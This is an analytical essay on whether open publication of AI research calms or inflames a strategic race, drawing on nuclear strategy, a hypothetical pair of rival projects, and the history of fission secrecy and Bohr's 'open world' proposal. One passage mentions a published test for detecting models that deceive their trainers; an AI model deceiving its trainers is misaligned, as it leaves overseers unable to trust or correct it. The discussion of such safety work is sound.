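# Whether Open Publication of AI Research Stabilises or Destabilises a Strategic Race

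## What would it mean for published research to stabilise or destabilise a race?

Open publication is the ordinary scientific practice of releasing results, usually with enough detail about methods for others to check and extend them. Artificial intelligence (AI) research developed under that practice. The organisations now building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, have to decide how openly to keep publishing. Their choice matters beyond science if they, or the governments behind them, see each other as rivals for a technology that could decide the balance of power. A published result then helps a competitor make progress and also shows it how far the publisher has got. Physicists faced the same choice in 1939, when news of nuclear fission raised the prospect of an atomic bomb.

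Whether openness calms such a rivalry or feeds it depends on what one means by calm, and on what exactly the rivals publish.

### Races and how they become unstable

A strategic race is a contest in which rivals try to reach a technology first, or to stay ahead in it, because they expect the leader to gain power over the rest. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, had such a race in mind in 2024 when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as very competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the recommendation as a sign that a racing narrative has taken hold in the United States. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,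 meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. If they are right, one side can start racing before the other does because of what it believes about the other.

Nuclear strategists distinguish two kinds of stability in a rivalry. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by speeding up its build-up or research. It was lacking in 1962, when fear for the survival of Soviet missiles helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to order a major expansion of the country's long-range forces. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when tension is high. Two states with missiles in unprotected silos lack it, because whichever fires first can destroy the other's weapons on the ground.

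The economist Thomas Schelling explained the logic of the second case in 1960. In a crisis, the fear of being pre-empted gives even a government that would prefer peace a reason to pre-empt. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines both conditions more narrowly than most writers do. He counts only the incentives that come from fear that an opponent will use nuclear weapons first, and he treats the two kinds of instability as one phenomenon on different timescales: a state that fears for its forces may fire them within minutes, put them on alert within days, or build more of them over years. The looser definition suits AI better, because a state that is behind may fear what its rival's finished system could do even if no missiles are launched.

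Many arms races arise from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but any such fleet could also seize German colonies and trade. Each government could find the other's ships alarming even if neither wanted war. Jervis argues that the strength of the dilemma depends above all on how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see, but otherwise it has to react to the first ambiguous sign.

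The largest such loss would follow if a rival gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). A state whose AI could locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher might have such an advantage, because its enemies could no longer count on being able to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that advantage is relative, and that against a nuclear power it would have to undermine the threat of nuclear retaliation. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the techniques of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. But even the prospect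 of a rival gaining one can do damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that some leaders who face a rival's "strategic monopoly" on power may turn to preventive action.

### Four kinds of openness

A project can be open in some ways and closed in others, though people often argue as if it must be one or the other. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, mainly distinguishes technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. Slightly finer distinctions are useful for analysing a race.

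Openness about methods means publishing the ideas, algorithms, code or training recipes that let others reproduce a result. Open weights are a trained model's numerical parameters, released so that anyone can run and alter the model. Openness about progress means letting others see what a project can do and how fast it is advancing, without revealing its methods. Openness about safety covers safety techniques, test results and incidents.

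A project can reveal how advanced it is without helping its rivals catch up, or the reverse. Suppose that two state-backed projects, Alder and Birch, both want to build superintelligence, and that Alder is ahead. Alder might keep all its code secret but let Birch's scientists put questions to its newest model for a week. Birch would then have a good idea of Alder's level but little idea of how to match it. Alternatively, Alder might publish the full training recipe for a two-year-old model and disclose nothing about its work since. Birch's engineers would gain a great deal from that, but its intelligence service would learn nothing about Alder's current level.

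Releasing weights falls in between. If Alder releases the weights of an older model, Birch can use and modify it at once, but does not get the training recipe or learn what Alder runs in-house. If Alder publishes only a test for detecting models that deceive their trainers, Birch can make its own systems safer without bringing their capabilities any closer to Alder's.

In practice, publishing one kind of information often reveals another. A paper on a new training method normally reports how well the resulting model scored, which also reveals progress. An honest account of an accident reveals some of what the system could do. Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques, provided it does not lead to too much openness of other kinds. The risk also depends on the form in which a method is shared. Krakovna argues that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard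 to reconstruct working code from a description. She was writing in 2016, and this difficulty offers less protection as AI systems get better at writing code.

### Spillover and visibility

Publication affects a race through two channels. Spillover is knowledge produced by one project that helps another. Visibility changes what each rival believes about the other's position. When Alder publishes, the two effects can be assessed separately. Spillover has occurred if Birch can now build something it could not build before, and visibility has had an effect if Birch has revised its estimate of Alder.

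Knowledge can spill over to rivals without publication, through leaks and theft. How much is stolen depends on how well a project guards its computers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think it possible that developers will, with AI's help, improve their cybersecurity enough to reliably prevent cyberattacks. So the effect of publishing a method is how much more a rival learns, and how much sooner, than it would have without the paper.

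When the leader publishes, the laggard usually gains more, and the gap narrows. When the laggard publishes, it may help the leader pull further ahead. There is a reasonable argument that a narrower gap is good for peace. If Birch is close behind, Alder cannot expect to dominate it, and Birch has less reason to fear the worst, put everything into catching up, or consider sabotage. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb involved a similar judgement. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The opponents' position is easier to defend if every gap is survivable.

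The argument that publication destabilises a race also starts from a narrower gap between competitors. A leader that is far ahead can pause to test its system and fix the problems it finds, but one with a close competitor may lose its lead by pausing. Bostrom puts this danger at the centre of his analysis of openness. The laggard is also tempted to skip tests, because it now has a chance of winning.

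Both arguments can be right, but about different gaps between Alder and Birch. Let *g* be Alder's lead in months, *s* the months of extra safety work its system needs before it is fit to run, and *d* the lead at which Alder could dominate Birch. Alder can do the safety work and still finish first only if *g* > *s*. Birch is safe from domination only if *g* < *d*. Suppose *s* = 6 and *d* = 18. With a lead of 24 months, Alder has time for the safety work but could also dominate Birch. If publication cuts the lead to 12 months, Alder still has time for the safety work and can no longer dominate Birch. If publication cuts the lead to 3 months, Alder can't do the safety work and still finish first.

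If *s* = 12 and *d* = 6, no lead satisfies both conditions, because any lead long enough for the safety work is also long enough for domination. Spillover can then only exchange one danger for the other. Nobody knows the real value of either number, and much of the disagreement over publishing AI methods is about these values, whether or not the parties put it that way. A lead also only allows Alder to be careful, and Alder might use the months to go faster instead.

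Visibility matters because AI rivals struggle to judge each other's capabilities. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win a confrontation, or each may overestimate the other and speed up to match progress that has not happened. Showing each side's true position would remove these errors. Niels Bohr argued for openness about atomic research during the Second World War in a similar hope that it could replace suspicion with confidence.

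Jervis supports a conditional version of the hope. He argues that inspection eases the security dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later ones, though it cannot guarantee that intentions will stay the same. If Birch would restrain itself as long as Alder did, seeing Alder's restraint is enough for Birch to hold back too, but if Birch would prefer to race while Alder rests, it will see that restraint as an opportunity.

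*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies the point to pacing, the practice of holding capability progress to a speed that safety work can match. It models AI firms whose internal capabilities become observable only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. Visibility helps by shortening the head start that a cheating firm can expect.

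But accurate information can also be alarming. Rendall and colleagues think that a state might risk even nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a self-reinforcing cycle. They also suggest that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it. If so, a convincing demonstration that superintelligence is possible could make war more likely. It might even improve arms-race stability while ruining crisis stability, by persuading Birch that it can no longer catch up and that attacking is the only way to stop Alder.

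Arms control involves a related problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that has to reveal where its bases are so that others can verify a weapon is absent from them, which makes the bases possible targets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare largely because monitoring has to reveal enough to assure compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state under inspection. An AI project that proves its level by opening its data centres would face the same trade-off. A 2026 commentary in the defence magazine War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

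There is some historical reason for caution about visibility. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven international crises between 1812 and 1969 in which neither side wanted war. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they concluded that abundant information does not usually make peace more likely. Their cases concern what open societies let slip in a crisis, which is quite different from what laboratories publish in calmer years, so the finding is stronger evidence against a general faith in transparency than against any particular disclosure.

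Publication also gives rivals only a partial view, because the publisher chooses what to show. If Birch can reproduce Alder's published result, it knows that Alder has got at least that far, but not whether Alder has got further. A suspicious government will assume that Alder is withholding its best work. Papers are therefore better evidence of strength than of restraint, though a frightened rival most wants evidence of restraint.

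Spillover and visibility can each push either way, which leaves four questions for the evidence to settle:

1. Does spillover bring the laggard close enough that it stops fearing domination?
2. Or does the narrower gap cost the leader its time for safety work, so that both sides cut corners?
3. Does visibility correct exaggerated fears, so that neither side speeds up on a false alarm?
4. Or does it reveal a lead that the laggard would sooner attack than live with?

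## Did withholding fission research slow the race for the atomic bomb?

In 1939 and 1940, a few physicists in the United States tried to keep discoveries about uranium out of scientific journals so that Germany could not use them to build a bomb. They failed in 1939 but mostly succeeded in 1940. Germany never came close to a weapon, and for decades many accounts partly credited the secrecy of an American measurement. Recent research on the German program makes that explanation hard to defend. The Soviet Union learned from spies much of what the journals no longer printed.

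### The attempt of 1939

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium's, when a neutron strikes it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Germany in December 1938. Physicists at once wondered whether the splitting nucleus released neutrons. If it released more than one, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb.

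The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. Drawing on letters and interviews, Weart (1976) reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard proposed a secrecy pact as early as 1935, under which physicists would share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

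By January 1939 Szilard was in New York without a post, urging Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission work secret. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and called it remote. Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

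On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who was as likely as Fermi to look for the neutrons. He warned of bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he asked for nothing definite, explaining that he was writing only so that Joliot-Curie would understand a cable he might send some weeks later if the Americans decided to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

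Szilard and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission at Columbia on 3 March, using a gram of rented radium. Fermi's group found them by a different method. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and had the journal delay publication.

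Then they learned that the Paris team had just reported the neutrons in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depends. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would have to agree to withhold his results too, because otherwise they could use his work without sharing their own.

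On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a specific plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to the journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that had detected some neutrons of a less important kind. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that anyone could keep truly important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

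Joliot-Curie refused Szilard's proposal to withhold fission research. In their first cable, his team said the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had reported the Washington group's detection of neutrons in February. Szilard replied that those neutrons, which emerge some seconds after fission, were harmless. Joliot-Curie answered that he favoured publishing now.

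Joliot-Curie gave his reasons in a letter of 19 April. Journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained what fission could mean for energy. He accepted an agreement in principle, but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. He wrote that these were his only reasons, but Weart, drawing on the team's later recollections, adds others. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The French also feared that if rivals published first, the French team would struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. And they found it hard to believe in a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were promoting. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but the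 cables point to the news report.

George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, then decided to publish everything. Szilard attributed the decision partly to a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they were already public, but Szilard had told the physicist in confidence.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. According to Weart, the paper led George Thomson to warn the British government, and in Germany it prompted Georg Joos to write to the education ministry and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth to write to the War Office. It may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences.

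This publication has a clearer link to official programmes than any other in the episode, but it probably brought them forward by months rather than creating them. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, though physicists tended to think that the next generation would build it. Another paper or physicist would very likely have alerted the same governments before long.

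### The censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States, which was still neutral, continued. In July, Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense".

In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper showing that uranium and graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction, and asked the editor not to print it yet. With Albert Einstein's help, he let the White House know that he would publish the paper unless the government asked him to withhold it and took some action on uranium. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis already in proof. Fermi and Anderson then measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons,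 and Szilard asked Fermi to keep the value secret. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side.

The government offered no help with secrecy. At a meeting in April an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin argued for censorship at the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, and became chairman of a small subcommittee on uranium. He then wrote to the editors of scientific journals on his own initiative. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, he circulated them to the subcommittee by post, and its members decided which to release. Breit promised to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, to protect the authors' claims to priority.

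Within a few weeks he controlled all American publication on fission. The scheme was voluntary, and the *Smyth Report* describes it as very successful. But there were fewer and fewer papers to control, because war work soon absorbed most of the physicists who would have written them.

### Graphite and the German programme

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen. Fermi and Anderson's secret measurement showed that carbon was suitable.

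In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Germany and concluded that graphite was unsuitable as a moderator. According to the usual account, which *Piles of piles* (2020) follows, their error made the Germans depend on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted. Weart thought that if the Americans had published their figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

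Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They recalculated the wartime results on both sides using modern data. Physicists of the time worked out absorption from how far neutrons spread through a material:

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here σₐ measures how strongly the material absorbs neutrons and σₛ how strongly it scatters them, N is the density of atoms, and L is the distance the neutrons spread. The Americans and the Germans both used a value of σₛ about a fifth too low, so both overstated the absorption.

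But Bothe's graphite really did absorb more neutrons than the American graphites. Park and colleagues put its corrected absorption at 7.7 millibarns, a unit for the probability of absorption, against 4.1 to 5.5 for the American graphites and 3.2 for pure carbon. The excess came mostly from boron, which absorbs neutrons more than 200,000 times as strongly as carbon does. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning a sample and testing the ash. But boron trapped in graphite escapes during burning, in a way nobody understood until the 1950s, so he attributed the excess absorption to the carbon itself.

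Bothe would have learned from the American figure that his sample was at fault. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found the boron contamination within months anyway. Bothe apparently never heard of this directly, so Germany's own restrictions on circulating results may have done more than American secrecy to keep him from correcting his error.

Knowing about the boron would not have been enough to produce graphite without it, because heating graphite drives off many impurities but leaves the boron. The manufacturer has to start with clean raw material. The Americans found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. German imports of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940, and the main German manufacturer turned to poorer substitutes made from coal. Park and colleagues conclude that abandoning graphite was rational given wartime shortages.

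Germany's rejection of graphite may have been slightly less inevitable than it looks. A manager at Siemens, whose graphite Bothe had used, told Werner Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer material in 1940. The Americans also came close to giving up on graphite before they found a pure enough coke to make it from. Publication could have given the Germans a reason to keep looking by showing them that pure graphite would work, but it would not have supplied the tonnes they needed.

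The German programme had larger problems in any case. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue that Germany never started a bomb project. Army Ordnance withdrew from the uranium work in 1942, and the research continued on a small scale. Its wartime budget was perhaps 10 million marks, compared with about 2 billion marks for the V-2 rocket and 2 billion dollars for the American bomb. Popp and colleagues think that a uranium bomb was beyond German means, and that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible only if a determined effort had begun by about mid-1940.

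The historian Mark Walker judges the German scientists' efforts more generously. He argues that they did what they could with the materials they had, while a government that expected to win soon gave new weapons little priority. Popp and colleagues reject the claim that the scientists worked as hard as they could. Both agree that the German state never undertook the industrial effort a bomb required.

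The Germans most lacked a sound idea of how a bomb would work. Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), thought that they never carefully estimated the critical size (the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction) and so tended to overestimate the size of a weapon. He and Otto Frisch had made that estimate in Britain in the spring of 1940, and their memorandum stayed secret. If secrecy did deprive Germany of one decisive piece of knowledge, it was more likely this estimate than the graphite value. Germany had theorists capable of attempting the same calculation, but according to Popp and colleagues, nobody ever asked them to.

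Bothe made his graphite measurement after the mid-1940 deadline, so his error can hardly have ruined a bomb project that was still on time. But Fermi and Anderson finished theirs in the spring of 1940. Had they published it then, the encouraging result would have reached Germany when it could have made the most difference.

### Two papers on the way to plutonium

Uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper suggesting a way round this problem. Turner argued that the common uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that should itself undergo fission. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium.

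Neither Fermi nor Szilard had thought of the idea in Turner's paper. Szilard wrote back to Turner at once that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and persuaded him to delay publication. According to Weart, Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb.

Three weeks later the *Physical Review* published the first half of the method. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reported that uranium struck by neutrons produces neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain objected to the publication, and their protests helped Breit win support for his committee.

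The conclusion was easy to reach without Turner. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told German Army Ordnance that a reactor could make a new explosive element out of uranium-238, although he was thinking of neptunium. By December the British physicist John Cockcroft was recommending research on plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, wrote in March 1943 that he had gone back to the American papers on the new elements after intelligence reports hinted at their importance. So the Berkeley letter did help a rival, but only three years later, after intelligence had prompted him to look. Turner's silence may have delayed rivals somewhat, but it can't have much delayed anyone who read the Berkeley letter with a bomb in mind.

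### What the silence revealed

Withholding papers keeps methods from a rival, but a sudden gap in the journals can reveal that something important is going on. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed such a gap early in 1942. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and when he looked through foreign journals for responses, he found none. The leading Western nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov inferred that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

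It is uncertain how much Flerov's letter mattered. Soviet intelligence had known since the autumn of 1941 that a British committee considered a bomb feasible, and Stalin's government did not authorise renewed uranium research until September 1942. But Flerov's inference was correct, and he needed only a library to make it. The censorship had reduced spillover, since he learned nothing about how to build a bomb, but it had also let him learn that the Americans took the bomb seriously.

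Szilard had read German silence in the same way. In April 1940 he told Joliot-Curie that Germany was reportedly preventing publication on uranium and working on it in secret. That month the American government's uranium committee also had a report that much of a leading Berlin institute had been turned over to uranium research. Both reports were broadly right, but neither showed how small the German effort was. Nobody in America could tell that Germany was not building a bomb, and the Americans raced to build their own partly because they feared that it was.

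### What the spies supplied

From late 1941 the Soviet Union could learn from spies what Western scientists did not publish. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had settled in Britain, worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, from 1944. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was still a teenager when he arrived at Los Alamos, independently passed on information about the same design. Having two sources mattered because Soviet leaders suspected that the Americans might be feeding them false information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was essentially a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

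Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union are fairly modest. In 1951, a committee of the US Congress put it at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which implies it saved them two or three years at most. The information helped them avoid design mistakes, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors. Holloway regards the shortage of uranium as a major limit on their pace.

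These figures cover all wartime espionage, which included far more detail than any physicist would have put in a journal. The papers that Breit's committee held back were probably worth much less to the Soviet Union, especially once its agents were supplying better material. Secrecy had a better chance of working against Germany. Popp and colleagues note that German intelligence apparently knew nothing of the vast American factories and had no desire to find out about them.

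### How much a few physicists could control

A handful of people came close to stopping publication of fission research in 1939. According to Weart, only the groups at Columbia and in Paris were then carrying out the crucial experiment. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, whom Szilard's friends had brought into the plan. But the plan needed everyone's consent, because a single paper would reveal the result to Germany and leave those who had stayed silent without credit. Szilard understood that silence could lose them credit, and he later suggested paying young physicists who held back their work.

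By June 1940 German troops were defeating France, and American physicists had become more willing to withhold research. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. The war had also stopped French and British journals from publishing such research. Breit therefore faced much easier conditions than Szilard had, so his success is weak evidence that scientists could sustain a similar pact among competitors in peacetime. Even in 1940, physicists could withhold only particular measurements and inferences, because newspapers had already spread the general idea of a chain reaction.

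Nobody can test how the war would have gone if the papers had been published, and Ord (2022), in a study of the bomb's development, warns that such a process might turn out differently if repeated. The records show what German scientists believed about graphite, but not whether they would have received money and an order to build if they had seen one more encouraging measurement.

A successful pact in 1939 would have slowed the Allies as well as Germany. The French estimate that alarmed Harteck also alarmed Thomson, and the British research that followed helped persuade the American government to expand its own programme in 1941. If the French had withheld the estimate, both sides might have started later, and the Americans might not have had a bomb ready by August 1945.

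## Why did Bohr think openness would prevent an arms race, and who disagreed?

In 1939 Niels Bohr had some doubts about Szilard's plan to withhold papers on fission, but went along with it. By 1944 he was urging the American and British governments to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before they used it, and to propose that all countries open their nuclear work to one another. He thought nothing else would prevent an arms race. Roosevelt and Churchill refused, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Bohr was right that the American monopoly would be short, but it is much less clear that Stalin would have accepted his offer or kept to it.

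### Bohr's argument

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. He had not expected anyone to build a bomb during the war, but in London he learned how far the Allied project had got. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in July 1944, another in March 1945, and a third for the US Secretary of State in May 1948. He quoted from all three in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), when he made his full case in public.

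His prose is roundabout, but the argument comes down to five claims:

1. The leader cannot keep its monopoly for long.
2. Rivals who work in secret fear one another's hidden progress, and race because of it.
3. Only international control, backed by inspection, can remove that fear.
4. Inspection on the necessary scale requires an "open world", in which countries know about one another's science, industry and military preparations.
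5. An early offer of openness costs the leader little, while a late one looks like a threat.

Bohr expected the monopoly to be short because bombs were getting easier to make. In 1944 he noted that the project, though immense, had proved "far smaller than might have been anticipated", and that the physicists kept finding simpler ways to produce the explosive materials. By 1945 he thought any country with large industrial resources might soon be able to follow. A lead like this shrinks even if nobody publishes anything, and once it is gone the former leader faces the danger it helped to create.

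Bohr wrote less about how secrecy causes fear. In 1950 he recalled that the fear of being left behind had led several countries to explore nuclear weapons in secret during the war. The United States, for example, raced against a German bomb that Germany was not building. By 1948 he also thought that closed borders had distorted each side's picture of the other's motives.

Inspectors would need access to "every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military". Bohr thought this could work because making the explosive materials takes large, unusual installations, whatever technical shortcuts people find. He also expected a less formal check, which Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Biological Warfare*: if a country's leading physicists all dropped out of sight, everyone else would know what they were doing. Flerov had drawn that inference about the Americans in 1942. But this check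 works only for countries whose scientists normally publish and travel, and Stalin's physicists did little of either.

Bohr's argument has an obvious circularity. States will not open their arms factories to a rival they distrust, and on Bohr's account they will go on distrusting it until the factories are open. He recognised this, writing that the necessary concessions would "hardly be conceivable" unless every country received a guarantee of common security in return. He thought the bomb would change what governments were willing to do, because it threatened all of them at once. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, which he supported with little more than hope.

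Timing mattered because in 1944 the Soviet Union was still an ally. The Americans would only have had to ask what each country would concede if such a weapon became real, and the answers would help to show who was sincere. Bohr warned that the same offer would look like coercion if they waited until the bomb was finished and other countries had begun building their own. By 1948 the chance to make an early offer had passed, so he argued instead that an offer was worth making even if the Soviet Union refused, because refusing would amount to admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause "when laid open to the world".

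How much Bohr's offer would have given away depends on the version. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, tried to clarify this in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in 1964. He explained that in 1944 Bohr wanted Roosevelt or an envoy to speak privately to Stalin about the bomb and their common responsibility for it. A public explanation would follow only if the leaders reached an understanding and the bomb worked. This would have revealed only a little, and only about progress. The open world that Bohr ultimately wanted would also have required openness about methods, which would have helped other countries build bombs if the agreement broke down.

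### How Churchill and Roosevelt rejected it

Bohr first persuaded Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, and then Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt. Frankfurter reported that the President was impressed and wanted to discuss the matter with Churchill, and Bohr took the message to London. Aaserud (2006) describes what followed in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, feared that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would be lost on a desperately busy prime minister. When Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings, Churchill spent much of the interview arguing with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly got to explain himself.

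Roosevelt received Bohr warmly on 26 August and promised to raise his ideas with Churchill. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and initialled a note that rejected any suggestion of telling the world about the bomb. They also ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at any rate made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". The main cause of suspicion was a letter from the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza inviting Bohr to Moscow. Bohr had shown it to the British secret service, which helped him write a polite refusal.

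Oppenheimer thought the leaders had totally misunderstood Bohr, since he had never proposed simply telling the world. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, was confused too. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), he described Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by Britain and America. Bohr wanted to avoid roughly that kind of peace.

But a clearer speaker would probably have failed with Churchill as well. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Churchill wanted an Anglo-American monopoly to secure the peace after the war, and was already worried about "the threat from the east". Bohr's actual proposal involved telling the Russians first, which Churchill was unlikely to prefer to telling everyone.

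### Others who wanted openness

Bush agreed with much of Bohr's thinking. Within days of the Hyde Park meeting, he suspected that Roosevelt meant to share the bomb only with Britain and control the peace of the world. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he warned that this might drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to a clash, perhaps in twenty years. He thought complete scientific interchange among all countries would make a secret race less likely.

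On 30 September Bush and James Conant, who ran war research with him, sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international body with access to laboratories, factories and military sites everywhere. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that historians trace the memorandum to the two men's worry that Roosevelt was "cavalier" about keeping a monopoly. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent it to Roosevelt.

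Bush also applied the idea to biological weapons, which he could discuss more freely. In October 1944 he suggested to Conant that regular international conferences on epidemics would give the world a fair chance of noticing a country preparing large-scale germ warfare. Wellerstein objects that "an invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism". States can run shadow programmes, and scientists can lie to other scientists. This is a good reason not to rely on scientific exchange alone, but it has less force against the full proposals for the atomic bomb, because Bohr, Bush and Conant all asked for inspection too.

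In June 1945, a committee of project scientists at Chicago, led by James Franck, reached similar conclusions. They argued in *The Franck Report* (1945) that secrecy could protect the United States for no more than a few years, because foreign scientists knew the basic facts and the Americans who had worked on the bomb would soon scatter to universities and take up related problems. They also doubted that the United States could rely on buying up the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union and its sphere of influence covered so much land that some deposits were likely to turn up there.

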